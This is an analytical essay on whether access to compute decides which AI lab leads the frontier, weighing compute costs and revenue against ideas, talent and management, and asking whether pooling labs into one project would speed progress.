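*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil and steel in earlier eras. The correlation between training compute and benchmark scores has held for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude. Companies also spend as if compute matters. OpenAI, for example, spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on payroll. IAPS disputes some commentators' claim that a shortage of chips makes labs more inventive. If having less compute were an advantage, it argues, companies would be selling their chips and universities would be producing a growing share of new algorithms.

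This is good evidence that more compute helps a lab, but weaker evidence about which lab will come first. If every frontier lab spends most of its budget on compute, the difference between them may come from something else.

**Efficiency.** With C for physical compute and e for efficiency, the leader's advantage over a rival in effective compute is

(C₁ × e₁) / (C₂ × e₂)

If two labs both adopt a method that triples training efficiency, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. Epoch AI uses this reasoning in its essay on labs with little compute, and concludes that a new method helps those labs catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Epoch AI thinks distillation does help them more, but probably not by enough to close a tenfold gap. IAPS adds that labs don't buy less compute when efficiency improves. After DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in late 2024 for roughly a tenth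 of the training cost, the leading labs went on to train larger models.

*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of posts on AI scaling, estimates that the cost of a frontier training system has been rising about sixfold every two years, while its compute has been rising about fourteenfold. The figures for 2028 and 2030 extend that trend.

| Year | Training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion |
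| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | $22–35 billion |
| 2028 | Trend continued | $150 billion |
| 2030 | Trend continued | $900 billion |

Other cost estimates for the 2026 system, which needs about a gigawatt of power, are $35–45 billion, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for a site of that size. A newcomer would have to multiply its funding by about 2.4 every year just to keep it at the same fraction of the entry price.

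Some newcomers have obtained enough computing power to compete at the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and about two years later it carried out the largest training run then known, though few founders have his wealth or his access to investors. *Import AI 436* (Clark, 2025) reports that two much less famous start-ups, Luma and Poolside, each planned a two-gigawatt site. Luma is working with a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and expects its site to be complete in 2028 or 2029. Clark took such plans partly as a sign of a frothy market. They show that a little-known company can find a backer for a project of this size, but not that it can get a working cluster built.

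The trend in prices also can't continue for long, even for the leaders. Nesov considered $150 billion only borderline plausible. That now looks too cautious, since OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round of $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised almost as much in November. The next step, to $900 billion, is much harder to imagine. If spending levelled off, Nesov expects compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, by about 2.2 times every two years. The entry price would then stop rising, and a late entrant whose funding was still growing could afford it.

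**Revenue.** OpenAI told investors in its March funding round that compute is "the strategic advantage that compounds". More compute produces better models and products, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief financial officer, supports this with the company's own figures. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Annualized revenue per gigawatt stayed at about $10 billion throughout.

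Three data points from a single company can't show whether growth in OpenAI's compute caused its revenue to grow or the reverse. OpenAI would also have ordered more compute because its revenue was growing, and demand for AI was pushing up both.

A comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic fits the premise less well. In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo headed "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI put its own capacity for 2025 at 1.9 GW, estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 GW, and expected its lead to widen. That same week, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI had just reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The two companies may not count revenue in the same way, but Anthropic seems to have been earning more with less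 compute.

Kim expected a shortage of compute to hold Anthropic back, citing Claude's frequent outages. Although the shortage was expensive in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. Too little compute can limit a lab's sales, but the lab with the most compute won't necessarily earn the most revenue.

### Compute as a threshold and as a ranking

"Compute decides the race" can mean two things. It can mean that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to have any chance of being first, in which case ideas, data, staff or luck can still decide the order among the labs that reach that threshold. It can also mean that labs finish in order of how much compute they have.

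Both meanings appear in Sutskever's emails. In June 2017 he wrote of the "minimum necessary cluster for being competitive", which is a threshold. In July he wanted an overwhelming advantage, which makes sense only if having more compute than rivals matters. Epoch AI's essay also uses both meanings. It calls compute the dominant factor in who "wins", but its conclusion is about which companies can compete at the frontier. Karpathy's suggestion that compute might be sufficient for AGI is stronger, but it still wouldn't determine which lab gets there first, since every lab with enough compute would get there.

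The four premises support the threshold well. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need ten times the leader's efficiency to catch up. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the lab's methods would have to be about two years ahead, which is hard to achieve when rivals copy advances within months. Rising prices also make it hard to buy enough compute to close the gap, and a lab with weaker models has less revenue to spend on it.

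The same calculation gives a very different result for the leaders. A lab with 1.4 GW needs to be only 36% more efficient to match one with 1.9 GW, which at the same rate of improvement means a lead of a little over three months in methods. If the two labs were equally efficient, the formula for converting compute into time, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, would put the smaller lab about a month and a half behind, so a delay in the larger lab's release could reverse the order.

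Total capacity also exaggerates OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in research compute. R&D takes about half of OpenAI's compute and over two thirds of Anthropic's, so the capacities in OpenAI's memo would give each lab a little over 0.9 GW for research. This comparison is rough because the shares come from different periods and one is measured in money, but it is enough to show that OpenAI's lead in total capacity is a poor guide to which lab could do more research.

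The circumstances of the memo also support this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent it after Anthropic had announced Mythos, a more powerful model. OpenAI's history fits a threshold better too. In 2018 Musk gave it no chance against Google without a dramatic change in resources. It then obtained billions of dollars from Microsoft and released the first reasoning model ahead of Google, which Sutskever estimated had once had more than 150 times as many GPUs. OpenAI probably could not have done this on donations, but it did not need to start with the most compute.

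### What the stronger claim needs

The claim that the lab with the most compute will win depends on differences in compute between frontier labs outweighing differences in efficiency. That is easy to believe if the gap in compute is tenfold, but much harder if it is 36%. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts more weight on efficiency than OpenAI's April memo did. It describes OpenAI's goal as getting more useful intelligence from every unit of compute, through better software, better models and chips of its own design. If efficiency depends heavily on a company's choices, a lab can't judge its position in the race by how many gigawatts of computing capacity it has.

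The largest owner or renter of compute would also have to use it to reach frontier AI first. OpenAI told its investors that its capacity let it offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people. Those users may bring in revenue later, but the chips serving them are not running experiments in the meantime.

The cycle from compute to revenue would increase the leader's proportional lead only if it ran faster for the leader than for its rivals. If every lab triples its compute each year, the leader's advantage in gigawatts grows, but the ratio between the labs stays the same. A lab that is behind can also raise the money to catch up if it persuades investors that it will do well, because they pay for expected revenue as well as current revenue. OpenAI's March round valued it at $852 billion. In May, investors valued Anthropic more highly, although OpenAI had just told its own investors that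 Anthropic was falling behind in compute.

Finally, a lead would have to last. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), observes that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. This makes even a short lead valuable, but the leader has to win it again with each new model. A small advantage in compute could settle the race only if being ahead made the next advance much easier for the leader than for everyone else. AI that does AI research might have that effect. Otherwise, the lab with the most compute has better odds of leading with each new model, but its rivals can still overtake it with the next one.

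## The case that ideas, people and conviction matter more

In 2020 Google had far more compute than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the Transformer three years earlier. Yet OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, each before Google offered the public anything comparable. People who doubt that compute determines who leads explain such results in different ways. Some credit conviction, meaning a lab's willingness to commit its compute to a single direction. Others think progress depends on new ideas, which a lab can test with little compute, or on people who know how to get the most from each chip.

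These arguments are mainly about whether more compute helps a lab reach frontier AI first. They also apply to how labs get the funding to buy compute, because investors often back a lab for its people or ideas before it has much hardware.

### Why Google did not build GPT-3

GPT-3 was cheap by Google's standards. The essayist Gwern Branwen estimated in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that it cost about $5 million to train. Training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Branwen wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain, then separate labs, had the hardware, budgets and people to build such a model but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

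The scaling hypothesis is that a simple network will keep getting more intelligent if a lab trains a larger version on more data with more compute. In Branwen's account, OpenAI's leaders believed this and Google's did not. Google Brain preferred research it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain's abilities module by module, and thought it still had to find the right algorithm for each. OpenAI could not beat a richer lab at that kind of research, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. Five months after GPT-3, no other lab had announced a model of the same type with even a tenth of its 175 billion parameters.

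Unlike Branwen, David Luan worked at both companies. He led engineering at OpenAI and later ran Google's work on large language models. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he explains that Google Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, at prices that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to put off their own work. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, was already talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017. Luan thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half its AI chips, it "would have destroyed us" at OpenAI. Shazeer also wrote an early internal paper predicting that language models would take up most of the world's computing. SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats the World* reports that decision-makers mostly ignored it and some laughed.

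Google's co-founder agrees with much of this. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin (2025) admitted that Google "messed up" by not taking the Transformer seriously enough and not investing in the compute to scale it up. He said the company was also "too scared" to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

Google overcame its reluctance to scale before it overcame its fear of releasing a product. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. That run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, eight times as much as GPT-3. But Google did not turn PaLM into a public chatbot before ChatGPT came out more than seven months later, and more compute would not have changed that.

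OpenAI's success with GPT-3 and ChatGPT also revealed to every lab that scaling up language models worked. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible. Google responded in time, although Branwen had predicted that competitors would be too set in their ways to respond until it was too late. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, and its Gemini models brought it back to the frontier. Sam Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025).

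All the frontier labs now bet heavily on scale, so believing in it no longer gives any of them an edge. Conviction can still matter when a direction is unproven, but acting on it now costs much more. Google could have tested the scaling hypothesis in 2020 for $5 million. A lab that wants to try something new at today's frontier scale needs hundreds of millions, so its investors or parent company must share its conviction.

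Google's recovery also shows how money protects a lab from its mistakes. The company misjudged language models for years, but its other businesses kept paying for chips and researchers. OpenAI had no such protection, and Branwen thought it would have been a footnote if its bet had failed.

### Sutskever's case for new ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who wanted an overwhelming hardware advantage for OpenAI in 2017, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab with far less compute than the leaders. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling up the same pre-training recipe because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Sutskever thinks the recipe will run out of data, and he doubts that 100 times more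 compute would transform what AI can do.

He sees the main problem as generalisation, the ability to apply learning to new situations. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Models can score highly on difficult tests and then, when a user asks them to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first.

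Some new ideas would only save compute. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may work through thousands of steps before it gets a score. A value function, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, would let the model learn sooner. Sutskever expects this to help, but says labs could get the same results without it, only more slowly. A richer lab could therefore make up for lacking such an idea by spending more, but it would be much harder to make up for lacking a method that let models generalise as people do.

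Sutskever argues that a lab can test such ideas on little compute. He and two colleagues trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two GPUs. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he reckons would equal about two of today's. He adds that OpenAI's o1 arguably wasn't especially compute-heavy either.

SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Sutskever said its research compute was closer to the big labs' than the difference in funding suggests, because the big labs use much of their compute for inference and divide the rest among many projects. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on compute at $2 per chip-hour, it could run about 57,000 H100s around the clock, more than enough to repeat the original Transformer experiments.

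That $1 billion would still be far less than the leaders have. OpenAI spent about five times as much on R&D compute in 2024. Anthropic uses most of its compute for R&D, so Sutskever's point about inference does not apply well to it.

Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without the compute to try them at scale. Sutskever agreed that the Transformer had become standard only after researchers tested it with more and more compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a single small test would have understated it. A small lab can test an idea at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows, but it can't be sure the trend will continue to frontier scale.

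AlexNet and the Transformer are also famous because they worked. They show that a great idea can be tested with little compute, but not how many ideas looked just as good in small experiments and then failed in large ones.

Brin also thinks ideas have contributed more than hardware. He said algorithms had improved faster than compute had grown over the past decade or so, and called compute the "dessert" after the algorithmic work. But he also said companies like Google would never turn down being at the frontier of compute. He was comparing what has driven progress over time, which doesn't settle which lab will lead if they all adopt the same algorithms.

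Sutskever himself expects rivals to catch up when a lab has a good idea. He noted that in the past, when one company made an advance, the others scrambled and soon had something similar. Even if a lab kept its method secret, competitors would see from its results that something different was possible. He also accepts that having much more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially when all the labs use the same approach. An inventor may also gain little from its idea, as when Google published the Transformer and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3.

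An idea gives a small lab a head start, which it has to use to get more compute before richer labs copy the idea. Secrecy can delay the copying, and Sutskever declined to explain his ideas to Patel. Investors may also fund an idea before anyone has proved it. SSI had no product when Meta tried to buy it, yet investors were discussing a $32 billion valuation. In such cases, good ideas, or a researcher's reputation for having them, help decide who gets the money for compute.

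### LeCun's departure from Meta

Yann LeCun had access to far more compute than most researchers when he decided to leave Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. In an interview quoted in Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, he said that doing what other companies were doing with large language models (LLMs) was "not my interest". He told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he could do his own work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun considers LLMs a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He also complained that Meta's product teams had passed over his researchers' new ideas in favour of safe, proven ones.

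*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the technical reasons. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. No model can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in each frame is unpredictable anyway. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the input into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another part of the model learns to predict the next summary instead of the next frame. Researchers have to prevent the encoder from producing the same summary for every input, which would make prediction easy but useless.

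LeCun wants to use this method to build a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts what happens next. A system could use the model to search for a series of actions that leads to a goal, even in a situation it had never encountered. He says that an LLM has to be trained for every situation it might face, and that no company can pay experts to write answers to every possible question.

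If LeCun is right, the labs with the most compute are using most of it on the wrong kind of model. But LLMs have kept improving quickly since he left Meta, and he admits he was surprised that predicting text worked so well. His objection about expert answers is also weakest for programs and mathematical proofs because, as he points out, a computer can check them. AI research is largely programming and running experiments on computers, so an LLM might learn to automate it without the understanding of the physical world that LeCun thinks it lacks.

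A lab working on world models would still need money. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). If its method works, labs with more chips can try to copy it. LeCun's experience at Meta supports the narrower claim that a company's compute does little for a new idea if managers want to use that compute for something else. Shazeer's experience at Google also fits this claim.

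### Getting more from each chip

Luan told Latent Space that this era of AI "is really a story of compute", but he meant how efficiently a lab turns chips into useful training. He said researchers learn many of the methods only by working at the largest scale and often don't publish them. He thinks this knowledge helps distinguish one lab's training programme from another's. He also thinks a research leader should move people and chips to the few ideas that are working and shut down others. In his view, Google did not routinely do this when he worked there.

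Good engineering alone could put a lab several months ahead. A lab at the top of Denain and Wu's 15–35% range for pre-training speed would get 2.3 times as many operations from the same chips as a lab at the bottom. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that would be a lead of about four months. Better choices of experiments could add to it. Frontier labs disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much they differ in engineering or choice of experiments.

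Google's merger of its two AI labs is a rare public example of a management decision that gave a frontier project more compute. Hassabis said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two such projects, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. If Google had split its research chips equally between two projects, each would have been a little over three months behind a combined project growing at the same rate. The merger was not the only possible reason for Google's recovery, since Brin had also gone back to work on Gemini and the company was spending more on AI.

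Labs can hire individual researchers with money, though good management may be harder to buy. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus was 2% of what OpenAI had spent on R&D compute in 2024, so a researcher who made that compute 2% more productive for a year would have been worth it. At a lab with a tenth of the budget, the same researcher would have had to make compute 20% more productive to justify the bonus. Labs with the most compute can therefore afford to pay the most for talent, which makes it harder for a poorer lab to catch up by hiring better people.

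Meta did hire some of the people it wanted, including several OpenAI researchers. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. A $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI also brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead the effort, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Leaves Meta to Build AMI Labs on 'World Models'*. Meta then had LeCun report to Wang, and LeCun left that November.

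It is hard to tell how much the new staff have improved Meta's models. The company recruited them after its Llama 4 models flopped, so the recruits were not responsible for that failure. Any later improvement could also have come from Meta's spending on chips.

Shazeer left Google in 2021 to start a chatbot company, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology and brought him back. By then Google was ready to give people like him the chips they needed. It already had the hardware when he first asked, but did not give it to him.

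Some researchers are hard to win over with money. Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI, and he told Patel that only one person, the co-founder who was then chief executive, left to join Meta. Investors had already given SSI enough money to carry on alone. A richer lab finds it harder to hire researchers when many investors will fund them to stay independent.

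## The case that dividing money among many labs slows the frontier

When investors fund well-known researchers to stay independent, they also spread the money for compute over more labs, which may slow the frontier. If progress depends on the largest training runs and experiments, five labs with a fifth of the chips each will reach a given level of capability later than one lab with all of them. This argument concerns only how soon the first lab reaches that level, regardless of which lab it is.

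### From a fixed total to a later date

If n labs split a fixed amount of compute equally, the largest run each can do is 1/n the size of the largest run by a single lab that owned all of it. This assumes that each lab would use the same fraction of its chips for the run. For example, if five labs split 5 million H100-equivalents, each has one million for its runs and experiments.

The labs also repeat one another's experiments. This could matter more than the size of the final training run, which took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If five labs each use 100 units of compute on experiments, and half of that goes to experiments that all five run, a single lab could learn as much with 300 units as they do with 500. It would need 50 units for the duplicated experiments and 250 for the rest, which would leave 200 for new ones. Nobody outside the labs knows how much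 they duplicate. Secrecy increases the waste, because a lab may use compute to discover that a method fails when a rival already knows it. Published papers and staff who change employers reduce it.

Labs also bid against each other for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a fixed budget buys about 23% less compute. It names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Labs compete for staff too, as Meta's offers to OpenAI researchers showed.

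The claim that labs slow the frontier by bidding up chip prices is weaker than the rest of the argument. Higher prices leave the number of existing chips unchanged and move money from labs to the owners of the chips, who then have a reason to build more. Bidding slows a lab with a fixed budget, but if total compute is fixed instead, the chips go to whoever pays most.

If money is split equally among n labs and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, each lab trails a single lab with all the money by T = ln n / ln g years. With twelvefold annual growth, five labs would be 1.61 / 2.48 = 0.65 years behind, or about eight months. Ten labs would be about 11 months behind, so doubling the number of labs adds only about three months.

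The calculation assumes that total compute would be the same either way, that a single lab could use all of it as effectively as five labs use their shares, and that methods would improve at the same rate. If the five labs duplicate a lot of research, a single lab's methods might improve faster and the eight-month estimate would be too low. If competition makes researchers more inventive, the estimate is too high. Under the formula, the single lab stays eight months ahead of where the five would have been, but its lead doesn't grow.

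### What a single American project could train

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a model such a project could train by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government would start the project, that the project would combine private companies' compute, and that spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo programme (0.8%) did at its peak. Those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

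The estimate comes from two methods. The first assumes an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth of the money spent on things other than hardware. If chips provide 30% more computing per dollar each year, that budget would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The second method projects Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gives hardware spending of around $230 billion a year and a total of 27 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, in a number format that doubles the H100's usual rate, those chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

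Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and about 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest model at the time. They thought the project would bring a training run of this size forward by about two years.

Only part of the gain would come from combining the companies' compute. Berg and Ho estimate that doing so, without any extra spending, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move scaling forward by roughly a year. They measure progress in training compute, which takes 12 to 14 months to grow four- to fivefold at a rate of fourfold a year. Methods also improve in that time, so at g = 12 a lab would need only seven or eight months to make the same gain in effective compute, which agrees with the result for five equal labs.

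The estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, already more than New York City's average demand, looks too low. Berg and Ho thought the power could come from gas plants due to open in 2027, with a planned capacity of 8.8 GW, if the government used its legal powers to put its own orders first. But 7.4 GW for 27 million H100-equivalents is only 0.27 kilowatts each, and OpenAI needed about 1.1 kilowatts each at the end of 2025. Even if chips became 40% more efficient in each of the next two years, as Berg and Ho assume, the project would need about 15 GW, more than the planned gas plants could supply. Their calculation includes a 40% utilisation rate, which may explain part of the difference, since a data centre must be able to supply its chips at full load.

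Berg and Ho also caution that the government might start such a project during a conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and then be unable to get the chips. They add that a lab can't go straight to a run hundreds of times larger than its last one. It first has to do smaller runs to find out what breaks, and those take time however much money it has.

### What companies have built without one

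The chips have arrived faster than Berg and Ho expected. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that the total had tripled in a year. If it tripled again in 2026 and half the chips were in the United States, the country would have about 30 million by the end of the year, 12 months before Berg and Ho's date. Spending has also grown faster than they expected, without governments having to order it. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget, though that figure includes buildings and covers every country.

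Training runs are still much smaller than the one Berg and Ho described. The informal estimate for Anthropic's Mythos is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1/150 of that size. If runs grew fivefold a year, they would take about three more years to reach it. The true gap could be smaller, because a year remains before the end of 2027 and labs have disclosed little about the size of their runs since early 2025.

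Division among companies can account for only a small part of the gap. Merging them would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which leaves a factor of around 30 unexplained. Most of that probably comes from Berg and Ho's assumption that the project would use every chip to train one model for 100 days. Real labs also use chips to serve customers and run experiments, and a single project would need to do at least some of that too.

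### Why one project might be slower

Competition has attracted much of the money that a single project would pool. OpenAI's founders sought billions because Google had so much more hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all financed Anthropic, partly to sell it computing power. Meta is spending heavily because it fell behind. Without rivals, some of these investors would have had less reason to hurry.

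The size of this effect determines whether division delays the frontier. If five labs attract twice as much money in total as one project would, each has two fifths of the single project's compute, and the delay falls from eight months to a little over four. If they attract five times as much, there is no delay.

Belfield expected private money to run short. He compared frontier AI to particle physics, where the cost of accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, until European governments pooled their funds to create CERN. In 2024 he thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms, and a trillion-dollar one would probably need state backing. He therefore proposed a joint project between the United States, its allies and the main AI companies. So far companies have kept paying, though mostly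 for many sites rather than one enormous cluster.

Belfield's closest model for the joint project is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with its allies and Lockheed Martin. He puts its initial development cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of a cluster that could carry out a 10^29 FLOP run. So governments can pool money on this scale, but he notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He ranks a joint project ahead of private and national ones on legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility.

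Davidson and Hadshar weigh the gain from pooled compute against the ways a single project could lose time in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and there might be less innovation with fewer teams competing. China might also respond by pooling its own compute, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. They don't know what the net effect would be.

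A commenter on the essay thought a single project would more likely slow progress than speed it up. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, how to debug a training run and which experiments to drop. With several labs, the frontier moves at the speed of whichever makes those decisions best. A single project would probably be worse run than the best of five, and the commenter thought a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could still lose to a well-run one. In reply, a co-author tentatively agreed, but could imagine disagreeing if the single project had much more compute.

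Berg and Ho's factor of four to five suggests how badly a project would have to be managed to fall behind. With five times the compute of each separate lab, it would fall behind immediately only if it got less than a fifth as much from each chip, which would be a lot of waste even for a government programme. Slower growth is a more plausible danger, because it can erase a large head start within a few years. The table starts with a fivefold advantage and assumes that the separate labs would have increased their compute fourfold and their efficiency threefold each year.

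| Growth in the single project | Its g | When its advantage runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the separate labs | 12 | Never |
| Efficiency grows twofold a year | 8 | After 4 years |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 | After 3.4 years |
| Both are slower | 5 | After 1.8 years |

A single project would therefore look best in its first year or two. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research within that time has more reason to favour pooling the money than someone who expects that to take a decade.

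Several labs can also try more approaches. If each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of thinking of a method, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. A single project could set up five teams, but its managers would have to keep funding the ones they disagreed with. Google's managers did not do that for large language models before GPT-3. The benefit is smaller when all the labs use similar methods, as most of today's leading labs do.

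Other readers of the essay disagreed about why nuclear fusion has progressed slowly. One blamed the supporters of a single reactor design, who won most of the government funding for about half a century and left little for alternatives. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, and that the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. The original Manhattan Project had hardly any existing Western work on a bomb to merge, so its success shows the value of a large effort but doesn't show whether combining existing efforts helps.

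Merging might also need a government order. Davidson and Hadshar observe that rising training costs will push some labs out but may leave more than one. If revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can share the market equally and both make a profit. With $300 billion of revenue and costs of $100 billion per project, three could break even. Competition may lower prices and reduce total revenue, so the market could support fewer projects than this.

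### How divided compute really is

The five labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 together probably used less than half of the world's supply. Epoch AI calls its figures tentative, especially those for Google and Meta, whose labs share chips with the rest of each company. The shares below assume that chips take three months to install, which would put 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

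| Lab | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | About 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | About 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | About 6% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | At least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | About 4% |

Merging all five labs would have created one with three to four times the compute of the largest. At g = 12, that is worth about six months, a little less than the gain from merging five equal labs.

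A larger amount of compute was outside the frontier labs. Social media companies used some of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Smaller AI developers used some, as did companies running open-weight models or working on video, biology and robotics. Merging the frontier labs would not give them any of this compute. To get it, a project would have to outbid the current users or take their chips by law.

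Compute can also move between labs without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved compute from a lab that had more than it needed to one that had too little. Anthropic may have paid well above the usual price, but the rental market did some of the reallocation that supporters of a single project would assign to a government.

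Compute is becoming less evenly divided among labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and they were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. At those rates, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

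While so much compute remains outside the frontier labs, a leader can grow by buying it, and a new competitor does not necessarily leave the leader with less. Once the leaders hold most of it, a lab can gain chips only if another lab gives them up or manufacturers produce more. The assumption of a fixed total therefore fits 2026 poorly but could fit fairly well by about 2030.

### What the new labs hold

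Reflection AI, an American start-up that releases open-weight models, has one of the larger publicly known compute contracts among the new labs. It is paying SpaceXAI $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029 for Nvidia GB300 chips in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The total over those 42 months is $6.3 billion. Reflection has also signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026).

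The number of chips in the SpaceXAI contract isn't public, but it can be estimated from the price. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts Anthropic's rate at SpaceX at about $3,800 per chip per month. At that rate, $150 million a month rents about 39,000 GB300s. Each draws about 3.1 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so together they need about 0.12 GW. That is the top of FutureSearch's range for Reflection's current capacity, 0.08 to 0.12 GW, and about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The rent is less than a twentieth of Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026.

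Reflection used part of this capacity for its first open model, Beam, released in October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300s, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At $3,800 a month per chip, renting them for that stage would have cost about $37 million. Beam scored 18 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed it 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed, according to FutureSearch. Reflection says it designed Beam to finish tasks cheaply, so a capability ranking doesn't fully measure what the company was aiming for. Even so, Reflection has not yet used its rented chips to advance the frontier.

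Other new labs have disclosed less. FutureSearch forecasts that by the end of 2028 Thinking Machines Lab will have 0.7 GW, mostly through a partnership with Nvidia, and Ineffable Intelligence will have 0.11 GW. Yann LeCun's company has published no figure. These forecasts rest largely on funding and announced deals, and a single large contract could make them wrong.

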